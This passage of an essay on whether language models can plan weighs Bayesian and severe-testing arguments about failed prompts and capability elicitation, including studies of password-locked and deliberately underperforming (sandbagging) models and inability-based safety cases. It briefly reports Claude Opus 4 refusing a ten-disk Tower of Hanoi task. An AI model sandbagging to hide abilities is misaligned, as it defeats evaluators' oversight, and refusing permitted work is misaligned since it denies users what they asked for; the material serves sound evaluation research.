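Both sides can therefore recommend nearly the same software, but they disagree about whether the model's part in it counts as planning. In slides for a 2024 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, Kambhampati limited his claim to "autonomous" planning, in which no outside program checks or completes the model's work. The standard is clear, but GPT-4's first drafts in Forest and Gripper nearly meet it.

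### Fair comparisons with people

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models using the false-belief test, in which a reader has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. A model trained only to continue text may fail to answer in the required format but still give the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

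A planning test could likewise compare the probabilities that a model gives to a useful next action and an illegal one, rather than ask for a whole plan. This would remove the answer format as a source of error, although choosing between two actions is much easier than finding six in the right order.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure on a test reveals a missing competence. Their example is a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of nerves. Factors outside the tested skill can lower a model's score too. The safety filter that blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro is an obvious case, and the instruction to give only the actions may be another.

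Andrew Lampinen found an example of unequal treatment in a 2022 study of sentences with nested clauses. Earlier work had concluded that models handled these sentences less reliably than people did, but only the people had received instructions and training. When Lampinen added a short prompt with much less content than the human training, large models outperformed the people. The Arizona group's human participants also had help that the models lacked, such as choosing their actions from a list.

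*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the human side of the comparison between people and models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. In language research, this can mean excusing people's mistakes as slips while expecting near-perfect scores from a model. A consistent tester would either excuse slips by both people and models or count them as errors for both.

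Similar complaints came up in a forum debate that began with *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2024). The writer pointed out that people aren't fully general reasoners without tools either, and gave the example of playing seven-dimensional noughts and crosses in one's head. eggsyntax also objected that the obfuscated problems went against English grammar for no good reason, as in "feast" an object from another object, and wanted someone to repeat the test with more natural wording. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thought the obfuscated problems would be much harder for people as well.

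Kambhampati replies that a fair test also has to account for preparation. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he compared the tests to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, but a correct answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on old interview questions. Language models have been trained on far more old questions than any person could read. Kambhampati renamed the actions and objects in the tests to make that preparation less useful.

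Each side has a fair point, but defenders can blame any failure on an auxiliary factor unless someone tests that explanation by changing the factor while keeping the problems the same. When DeepMind switched from English to PDDL, Gemini's score on plain Blocksworld doubled, which is good evidence that the notation had limited its performance.

### The burden of proof

In the forum post, eggsyntax also argued that readers should by default be sceptical of claims that language models could never do something. According to eggsyntax, people, often Gary Marcus, kept making such claims, and the next version of the models kept proving them wrong.

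*Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper about language and meaning, had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. From the answers, it concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and argued that it was also beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. GPT-3 could do sums of that size the same year.

Kambhampati gave the New York Times a reasoning problem as an example of one that current models fail. A commenter called Violet Hour found the problem's wording needlessly hard to parse and reformatted it, and Claude 3 Opus then appeared to have no trouble with it. But eggsyntax got a correct answer from the same model with the original wording, so the wording can't fully explain the failure. The original failure may have come from a different model. Violet Hour still had some sympathy for Kambhampati's view that models do something closer to retrieval than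 to reasoning.

The record of failed predictions that models will never do something is a good reason for caution, but it overstates how often such predictions are wrong. They have no deadline, so events can refute them but can't confirm them. Any list of settled ones will therefore contain only wrong ones, even if most such predictions are true. A fairer record would use claims that name a model, a task and a date. Some of those have held up, including the claim that GPT-4 did badly on obfuscated Blocksworld with every single-answer prompt that researchers tried.

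The post also included a theoretical argument. Mathematical work shows that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can in principle carry out general reasoning if it writes out intermediate steps. This refutes the claim that the architecture alone makes planning impossible. But as eggsyntax acknowledged, it doesn't show that training has produced a model that plans.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, instead put the burden of proof on anyone who says an AI agent can plan. They argue that such a person should show a record of the agent's actions that a validator has checked. The two demands are compatible, since both require people to support the claims they make.

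### Clever Hans and tailored prompts

Better prompts are the natural way for defenders to overturn a claim that models cannot plan. Kambhampati's main objection is that the person writing the prompts may be doing the reasoning. The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, illustrates this concern. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

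In the Communications of the ACM column, Kambhampati describes a person who knows the answer and keeps prompting until the model gives it. He argues that the model is only guessing, so the person deserves the credit for a correct answer. The method doesn't work when the person can't recognise a correct answer, which is when help would be most valuable.

Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. Someone who replies "think again" until a correct plan appears will succeed within ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the reply has no effect on the model.

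The objection is strong against conversations of this kind but weaker against most of the experiments described so far. Kambhampati's column applies it to chain-of-thought prompting, but in the usual version of that technique a person writes the prompt in advance and then leaves the model alone. DeepMind's self-critique prompt was also written in advance, and Gemini used it on 600 problems with nobody telling it when to stop. A fixed prompt can still contain the solution method, as the AoT+ examples did. Kambhampati suggests two questions that separate these cases well: who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompt adds knowledge of the problem or only urges the model to try harder.

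Critics also complain that a prompt tailored to one class of problem is of little use. That is a fair criticism of the stacking prompts described earlier, but it applies poorly to the program-writing studies. Silver and colleagues used the same three requests in all seven domains, and Corrêa and colleagues used a single prompt template across eight domains. Neither study's prompts explained how to solve the domain being tested.

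General-purpose prompting doesn't always help, though. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six prompting strategies on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, using four models. Chain of thought and a similar method, in which the model first outlines a plan, raised success by up to 20 percentage points for three of the models. None of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But with only 40 solvable tasks, a 20-point gain is eight tasks, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The more elaborate strategies also used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request.

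One result in the same study supports the defenders. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance. When the models had to act step by step through a set of tools, and one illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40 per cent. But they could still have requested the task description, written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The drop therefore came from how the models approached the task, and the lower score does not show the limit of their planning ability.

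### How the two sides' positions changed

The critics began with a broad claim about weak models. In a TechTalks interview carried by The Next Web, Kambhampati said GPT-3 had been good at extracting plans from written descriptions, so his group wondered whether it could also produce plans. In informal tests, it was "pretty spectacularly bad" at this. The group's June 2022 preprint was titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

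By 2023 the claim had become a theory of what the models do. Kambhampati's column described it as "universal approximate retrieval", a loose matching of new questions to remembered text. He allowed that more fine-tuning might raise the scores, but said this would only turn planning into retrieval, without proving that models can plan. That makes the theory hard to test, because it can explain both good and bad scores after fine-tuning. It would not so easily explain success on problems unlike those in the training data.

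Valmeekam and colleagues classed o1-preview, released in September 2024, as a reasoner instead of a retriever. When discussing the older models, they now wrote that approximate retrieval alone cannot solve planning "generally and robustly", a more careful claim than the title of their 2022 paper.

eggsyntax had taken the group's results seriously. In June 2024, the post listed Blocksworld among the three strongest pieces of evidence that language models lack general reasoning, and gave a 75 per cent chance that models would keep improving on Blocksworld and on a set of visual puzzles as they grew. In November, after o1-preview, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) raised this to 100 per cent. It also raised the chance that models built on the current architecture would do original AI research from 65 to 80 per cent. A later summary, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, declares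 the question "answered to my satisfaction", with no fundamental obstacle in the architecture.

The November post accuses the critics of adding new demands once o1-preview had met the old ones. The charge is partly right. In its 2024 paper, the group asks for low cost and efficiency, and acknowledges that the original benchmark ignored efficiency. Its reason is that the time and cost of earlier models depended only on the length of their answers, whereas o1-preview's varied with the difficulty of the problem. But Kambhampati had already stressed correctness guarantees in 2023, so that demand was not new.

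eggsyntax's forecast had some flexibility too. It concerned what would happen as models scaled up, but o1-preview's gains came at least partly from a new kind of training and from much longer reasoning. They are good evidence that language models can improve at planning, and weaker evidence that size alone would have been enough.

Researchers outside this argument also changed their assessment. In March 2025, Corrêa and colleagues wrote in a paper on heuristics that language models "fail to plan reliably", even with explicit reasoning. Later that year, the same three researchers tested newer models on difficult new tasks and reported that the best ones rivalled competition planners.

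Kambhampati still argues that models have limits, but he now points to different ones. By 2026 his group was disputing whether the text that reasoning models write counts as thinking. In April 2025, PPC Land reports, he wrote that neither ordinary nor reasoning models can go beyond "the humanity's knowledge closure", a step he considers necessary for true discoveries. It is unclear what would refute this claim. If the closure includes everything that follows logically from what people already know, it contains the proof of every theorem not yet proved and the solution to every classical planning problem. If it includes only what people have already worked out, one new proof by a model would refute the claim.

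## How far should repeated failed prompts lower belief in an ability?

Critics and defenders disagree about what GPT-4's failures prove partly because they mean different things by "can". They also make different assumptions about how likely the prompts were to reveal an ability if GPT-4 had one. Given a definition of "can" and an estimate of that likelihood, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a run of failures should lower belief in the ability.

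### Three meanings of "can"

According to Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), researchers mostly take a model to be able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling settings and any software around the model. "Reliably" excludes cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary program that picks every token at random whatever the input. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of writing a correct plan for any problem, but nobody would say it can plan.

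The claim that some prompt would work is almost impossible to refute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Some prompts also solve the problem for the model. Harding and Sharadin count any function that turns a problem into an input as a prompting strategy. One such function runs the planner Fast Downward and puts the finished plan in the prompt with a request to copy it, so a model that can copy text would count as able to plan.

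*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) makes the definition look even weaker. It proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The proof concerns one specially chosen network, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 has this property, but it shows that "some prompt works" can be true of a network when the prompt supplies the whole method.

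A claim that prompting will fail is testable when it limits the search for prompts and names a success rate, as in "no prompt that two engineers can find in a month gets GPT-4 to solve half of the obfuscated problems". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar idea, with a limit on computation. It sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them, and counts a task as feasible only if that probability reaches a threshold, δ, to separate a stable ability from lucky guesses.

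A benchmark score is cruder, because it averages over problems. A score of 4 per cent could mean that a model solves every problem one time in 25, or that it always solves the same few. The Arizona group's resampling experiment helps distinguish these cases. GPT-4 solved 4 of 100 obfuscated problems with one answer and 14 within 25 tries. If it had had a 4 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved about 64 within 25 tries. So its chance on most of them was probably far below 4 per cent, although the repeated tries also used a higher temperature.

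Harding and Sharadin propose a third definition, the conditional analysis. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, so the definition doesn't assume that models have intentions. A tester can check this by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Similarly, a model that is planning should change its plan when the goal changes, but not when the request is slightly reworded.

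This definition handles the copied plan well. If the tester changes the problem but leaves Fast Downward's old plan in the prompt, a copying model gives the same answer as before, which shows it wasn't planning. Under this definition, some failures also don't count against a model. Claude Opus 4 refused to do the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so it never attempted the problem. Similarly, a filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, and Harding and Sharadin would say that the filter masked whatever ability DeepMind's later tests revealed.

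But the conditional analysis can lead us to discount too many failures. Suppose GPT-4o gives the same plan for an obfuscated problem after the goal has changed. It may have misunderstood the request, or it may be unable to plan in that domain. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards the answer in both cases, though they warn against trusting the result when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems. It is also unclear how to treat the renaming itself, which leaves the PDDL problem unchanged but alters what the text means to a reader of English.

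Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they also suggest that if a little training produces an ability, the original model probably had it. They measure "a little" against the computation used in the original training. By that standard, fine-tuning a model like Gemini 1.0 S on 25,500 Blocksworld problems is very little training. But teaching a model a new, narrow skill may also take little computation, so we can't tell from the amount of training whether the model already had the skill.

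The budget definition is the most useful of the three for judging a run of failures, because a tester using it can say in advance what would count as a success.

### What 600 failures rule out

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the 600 obfuscated problems without an example. If its true success rate with that prompt was r, the chance of 600 failures in a row was

(1 − r)⁶⁰⁰,

which drops below 5 per cent once r exceeds about 0.5 per cent. We can therefore be fairly confident that the prompt would succeed on fewer than one in 200 problems of this kind.

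With a solved example in the prompt, the same model solved 19 of the 600 problems, or 3.2 per cent. At that rate, the chance of solving none would be about four in a billion. The bound of 0.5 per cent was correct for the prompt without an example, but it did not hold once an example was added. Testing 6,000 problems without an example would have tightened the bound to 0.05 per cent, but would not have shown the effect of adding one.

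Testing a prompt on more problems will settle how often it succeeds, but only trying different prompts can settle whether another would do better. The Arizona group's 2024 comparison included 10,600 answers from nine models to obfuscated problems, but it used only two prompts.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models, and estimates that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2 per cent state anywhere in the full text whether reasoning was on or off. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without such details is a claim about one test configuration. They studied how researchers report results and did not rerun any tests. Many of the reported failures might therefore persist with better prompts.

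### Updating on failures

Let p be the probability that a model has the ability before anyone tests it, and let m be the probability that every prompt misses the ability if the model has it. Assume for now that a model without the ability always fails. All the prompts can then fail in two ways. Either the model has the ability and they all miss it, with probability pm, or it lacks the ability, with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability after all the failures is

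pm / (pm + 1 − p).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that p, the probability of the ability before testing, is 0.5. A tester tries 20 prompts, each with a 0.2 chance of finding the ability if it is there, and all of them fail. If the prompts are independent, m, the chance that all 20 would miss an ability that is there, is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The probability of the ability then falls from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent.

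Independence is a lot to assume, though. One team's prompts often share an answer format, a length limit or a belief about what the model needs. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all 20 prompts share a blind spot, a common feature that hides the ability from every one of them. Then

m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.012 ≈ 0.21,

and the probability of the ability falls only to about 17 per cent.

| Failed prompts | Probability of the ability, independent prompts (%) | Probability of the ability, one-in-five chance of a shared blind spot (%) |
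|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 44 | 46 |
| 5 | 25 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 16.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 16.7 |

More failures on prompts of the same kind can't push the figure in the last column below 16.7 per cent, because m is always at least 0.2. After 20 failures, if the model has the ability, there is a 96 per cent chance that a shared blind spot is hiding it. A twenty-first prompt of the same kind would barely change the figure, and the tester would do better to look for what the first 20 have in common. In 1968 the US Navy searched extensively off the American east coast for the lost submarine Scorpion and found nothing. The wreck lay southwest of the Azores, so searching the same water again would not have helped.

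*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how strongly a small chance of shared failure can limit confidence. In one example, witnesses identify a suspect in a police line-up, and the probability of guilt starts at 50 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agrees lowers that probability, because imperfect witnesses who all agree are more likely to have seen a biased line-up.

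The calculation for prompts assumes that a model without the ability always fails, whether or not the prompts have a blind spot, so extra failures never raise the probability that the model has the ability. But real models without an ability sometimes succeed by luck, so a score of zero on every attempt can be a reason to inspect the test. The zeros on Apple's impossible river crossing puzzles should have led to such an inspection.

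The starting probability also matters. With 20 failures and the one-in-five chance of a blind spot, someone who began at 90 per cent ends at 65 per cent, while someone who began at 10 per cent ends at 2 per cent. Both have cut their odds by the same factor of nearly five, but they still disagree about whether the model has the ability. This may partly explain why the dispute over planning lasted so long. Kambhampati had a theory that language models retrieve text instead of reasoning, and eggsyntax had a list of earlier predictions of inability that had failed.

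### Variety and the obfuscated problems

A tester who can run only 20 prompts will learn more by varying them. Suppose each kind of prompt has an independent one-in-five chance of never eliciting an ability the model has. Twenty failures should then lower belief in the ability much more if the prompts were all of different kinds than if they were all of one kind.

| How the 20 prompts divide | Probability of the ability after 20 failures (%) |
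|---|---|
| 20 of one kind | 17.3 |
| 10 each of two kinds | 7.6 |
| 5 each of four kinds | 4.4 |
| 1 each of 20 kinds | 3.0 |

Ten failed prompts of two kinds, five of each, would lower belief in the ability to 17.6 per cent, almost as far as 20 failed prompts of a single kind. Prompts count as different kinds only if they differ in something that might be hiding the ability, such as the notation, the number of solved examples or the space for written working, and not just in wording.

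By this measure, the evidence that GPT-4 lacks the ability to solve obfuscated Blocksworld is much stronger than the evidence for other models of its time. If we count the Arizona group's techniques for GPT-4 as eight prompts, the probability that it has the ability falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent under the illustrative assumptions, and probably lower because the techniques varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B received two prompts each, which would lower the probability only to 42 per cent. Testing more models with the same two prompts doesn't help much, since any weakness in the prompts could affect all the models.

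Even the GPT-4 prompts may all have missed an ability for the same reason, since none contained more than one solved example. Given 16 examples by Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22 per cent of the obfuscated problems. That can't show what GPT-4 could have done with the same prompt, but it is some evidence that prompts with so few examples can miss an ability.

That result counts as finding the ability if the ability means solving a fifth of the problems, but not if it means solving half. Someone who says that 2024 models "couldn't do" obfuscated Blocksworld should therefore say what score they mean. The calculation also needs better values than 0.2 and one in five. A tester could estimate how often a set of prompts misses an ability by trying the prompts in cases where the ability is known to exist.

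### Absence of evidence

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) examines the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He asks how probable the absence would be under each of two rival hypotheses. His main example is the fossil record. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms between them should once have existed. Failing to find their fossils counts against common ancestry if that failure was less likely with a shared ancestor than without one. But few animals leave fossils that anyone finds, so the failure was likely either way and counts for little.

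The same reasoning applies to a single prompt. If the prompt had a 20 per cent chance of revealing an ability the model has, its failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to 44 per cent. If the prompt had a 1 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 49.7 per cent. If nobody has tried any prompts, the lack of a success is not evidence against the ability.

Sober also discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington, in which someone fishes with a net whose holes let small fish escape. The net would catch only large fish however many small fish were in the lake. Similarly, if all the prompts share a blind spot that hides an ability, they will fail to elicit it even if the model has it, so repeated failures with these prompts shouldn't lower belief in that ability.

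Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only when a search was very likely to find it. Researchers who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence they had little reason to expect. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. On Sober's approach, a failed search is strong evidence only if it had a high chance of success, but a weaker search still provides some evidence. Brewer's point is still useful for prompting. GPT-5-mini's failures in Sokoban corridors were poor evidence about planning, but investigating them showed that the model miscounted squares.

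### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks how hard a test would have been to pass if the claim were false. Mayo (2019) says in *Severe Testing* that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done that could have refuted it. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* sets out the more formal definition that Mayo developed with Aris Spanos, which has two parts. The results must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give results that agreed less well if the claim were false.

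The claim "this model cannot do the task" easily meets the first part, because every failed prompt is consistent with it. The second part requires that at least one prompt would very likely have succeeded if the model could do the task. The probability of this is 1 − m. In the illustrative example, it is 99 per cent for 20 independent prompts and 79 per cent once there is a one-in-five chance of a blind spot. With the same chance of a blind spot but only two prompts, it is 29 per cent, so two failures are a very weak test of the claim.

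Mayo's standard doesn't use a prior probability, so a claim can be highly probable without being well tested. Someone who is 98 per cent sure, for theoretical reasons, that no language model can plan will be at least as sure after a model fails on two bad prompts. The theory may be good, but the prompts have added almost nothing to that confidence. An abstract that reports the failures and concludes that models can't plan may lead readers to think the experiment established this.

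Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, says that a claim gains support only to the extent that the test could have exposed its flaws, which makes severity a matter of degree. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* criticises how the severity measure behaves as samples grow, and argues that the threshold for passing must depend on sample size. But that problem concerns the amount of data, and a better threshold would not reveal a blind spot in the prompts.

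### Is the elicitation asymmetry right?

Failed prompts can be evidence against an ability, so the strong form of the asymmetry, that no number of failures is evidence, is wrong. In the formula above, the probability of the ability falls whenever m is less than 1, meaning that the prompts had some chance of succeeding if the model had the ability. Failures leave belief unchanged only if success was impossible or if a model without the ability would have been just as likely to succeed. Gwern's original remark was more careful because it was about what sampling can prove. No finite set of failures proves that every prompt would fail, but courts and laboratories routinely reach conclusions without that kind of proof.

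The other half of the asymmetry, that one success proves the ability, also needs qualifying. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly answers 57 without adding the numbers. They also cite two real cases. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect. BERT, an earlier language model, scored well on a test of logical inference largely by following simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

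Bayes' rule also applies to successes. A success is evidence of the ability to the extent that a model with the ability was more likely to produce it than a model without it. Searching through many prompts weakens this evidence. Suppose a model without the ability has a 5 per cent chance of passing with any one prompt, through luck or an unintended hint. Over 20 independent prompts, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. If a model with the ability would almost certainly pass at least once, and the tester reports only that some prompt worked, the probability of the ability rises from 50 per cent to just 61 per cent.

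Luck can't explain Gemini's 227 correct plans on 600 obfuscated problems, but memory of the published words or hints from the solved examples might. Critics can at least look for hints in the prompt.

In practice, a misleading success is still easier to rule out than a hidden ability. The main ways a success can mislead are familiar, and a tester can usually guard against them with a validator and a fresh set of problems. The ways a prompt can hide an ability are harder to list, so the chance of missing an ability depends partly on prompts nobody has thought of yet. In 2023, for example, few people would have guessed that restating the position of every block would nearly double GPT-4's score.

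## What must an elicitation effort include before "it cannot" is credible?

To estimate how often a set of prompts would miss an ability, testers need positive controls, which are cases where they know the ability is present. Medical laboratories include a sample that should test positive for the same reason, because a faulty test that never came up positive would clear every patient.

### Models with a hidden ability

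In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made positive controls by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The researchers used the password to confirm that the ability was there, then tried to recover it without the password, mainly by fine-tuning.

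On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. The study is weaker evidence about prompting, because Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make the locks resistant to clever prompts.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading answers and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had judged only one of the five correctly. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but training on other tasks did not.

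*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a newer method that works without changing the model's weights. It resets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly. In eleven locked models this recovered about as much as fine-tuning did, but it failed against a type of lock that disrupts the activity again each time the model runs. The method also needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which testers may not have if the model has never succeeded at the task.

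Fine-tuning can miss an ability too. If the demonstrations are often wrong, or the model can't imitate them well, adding more won't bring the model to its full performance. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers instead of demonstrations, but the model has to produce some good answers before training can reinforce them. Greenblatt and colleagues got worse results in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at the subject.

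These experiments weaken one piece of evidence from the planning dispute, that Qwen2-7B solved no obfuscated planning problems after fine-tuning on ordinary ones. Training on other tasks did not recover hidden abilities in the auditing game, so Qwen might have scored zero even if it could solve the obfuscated problems. However, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, so whether training on one task recovers ability on another probably depends on how closely the tasks are related.

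As in the planning studies, a success after fine-tuning is ambiguous, because the training may have taught the model the skill rather than revealed it. In the auditing game, some of the models that were not hiding any ability also improved. This ambiguity doesn't weaken a negative claim. If a model still fails after good training on the task itself, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failed prompt.

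Planning research has had one positive control by accident. DeepMind's self-critique results show that Gemini 1.5 Pro could solve most plain Blocksworld problems. It solved only 18.5 per cent with the Arizona group's one-example English prompt, so that prompt failed to elicit most of the model's ability. o1-preview, however, solved nearly all the plain problems with a simple prompt and no example. A control has to resemble the model under test, because a prompt that works on a model trained to reason may fail on one that reasons at length only when told to.

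### What evaluators ask for

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have to decide how much elicitation is enough, because if they miss an ability, someone might release a dangerous model. METR (2024), a research organisation that does such testing, tells evaluators in its elicitation guidelines to keep a practice set of tasks separate from the test set. On the practice set, evaluators fine-tune the model to follow instructions, give it tools, improve the prompts and review its failures, handling each according to its type.

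| Type of failure | What METR recommends | Example from the planning studies |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to the ability | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success | The safety filter that blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro; the impossible river crossings |
| Real: no obvious fix | Try to fix it on the practice set, then let any that remain count | Gemini returning the same faulty plan after a correct critique |
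| Trade-off: a fix here may cause trouble on other tasks | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice set only | Gemini 3.1 Pro reaching its token limit on obfuscated tasks |

Counting a spurious failure as a success is cautious in a test of whether a model is dangerous. It would be too generous in a planning test, where Claude Opus 4's refusal to do the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi would count as a solution. Rerunning the test with a prompt that insists on the full list of moves would be fairer. METR acknowledges that evaluators who misclassify failures can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities.

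Evaluators can stop work on the practice set once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team tests that claim by trying to find one. METR also recommends checking the whole procedure on a familiar model, and suggests testing it further on a password-locked model.

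METR lists low scores on easy tasks as a warning sign that the elicitation may be poor. GPT-4o scored zero on the problems with misleading words, though some need only two actions. Under METR's guidelines, that score would have been a reason to examine the prompt before drawing conclusions about the model.

METR (2024) says in its companion protocol that the computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of having a person do it. Suppose a person on $15 an hour needs two minutes for a Blocksworld problem. The labour costs 50 cents, so the model should get at least a dollar. GPT-4 cost about two cents per problem in the Arizona group's 2024 comparison, so a dollar would have paid for more than 50 short answers, or one answer with a lot of written working.

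A budget can still be too small. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends testing a model at several budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's ability. In one of AISI's cybersecurity suites, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. But on a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends reporting ability as a function of the computation used.

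GPT-4 scored 14 per cent on obfuscated Blocksworld with repeated sampling, but this was only a lower bound because the score was still rising when the Arizona group stopped at 25 tries.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist for AISI researchers. They are expected to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, vary the prompts, provide suitable tools, fix glaring failures, and keep test data out of tuning. They also report experiments that didn't work, so others can see how much was tried before something succeeded.

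Testers can try a wider variety of prompts if they use fewer problems. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that measuring average performance requires large samples, but finding the most a model can do does not. One prompt on 600 Blocksworld problems takes 600 answers, as do 20 prompts on 30 problems. Testing one prompt on all 600 gives a precise score for that prompt, but testing 20 is much more likely to find one that works, which a tester can then confirm on a larger set of new problems.

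In its protocol, METR also tells evaluators to adjust a score for what further training or several more months of elicitation might add before comparing it with a safety threshold. METR described its 2024 guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of such institutes, still refers readers to METR's protocol for tests of AI agents.

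### Arguments from inability

Negative claims matter most in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the nuclear and aviation industries have long relied on them. An inability argument holds that an AI system is too weak to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps:

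1. A team of testers identifies ways in which the system could cause unacceptable harm.
2. The team designs proxy tasks that any system capable of this harm should be able to do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The system will not gain these abilities while it is in use.
6. The team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users would be.

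The hidden-ability experiments support the fourth step when evaluators have good demonstrations of the task, but cast doubt on it otherwise.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a cyberattack example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer has to show that a model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The case includes a separate claim that the testers brought out the model's abilities as fully as this risk requires. That claim could fail in several ways. For instance, a hostile state might have better training data than the testers, so Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin. At the most demanding standard, testers should ideally stop only when no known method would predictably bring a large improvement.

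These arguments seem to conflict with the elicitation asymmetry, which evaluators usually state as a bound. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), successes establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this view common in the field and describes the usual reason for it, which is that a claim of inability "is only as good as the effort spent asking".

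An inability argument needs only good reason, not a proven ceiling, to think that particular people with limited skill and money won't get the model past a threshold. If a better-equipped team has tried hard and failed, that is good evidence that less capable people will fail too, even though an undiscovered prompt might still work. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for less elicitation when the attackers are unskilled. Similarly, ordinary users may be unable to get a working plan out of a model even when a specialist team can.

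Arguments that a model lacks an ability also stop holding as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on such arguments, while later ones will argue that models' dangerous abilities will not lead to harm.

### A checklist and three audits

The evaluators' guidance yields eight questions to ask about any negative claim. The table applies seven of them to the Arizona group's PlanBench studies up to September 2024, its *Chain of Thoughtlessness* paper, and Corrêa and colleagues' test on competition tasks.

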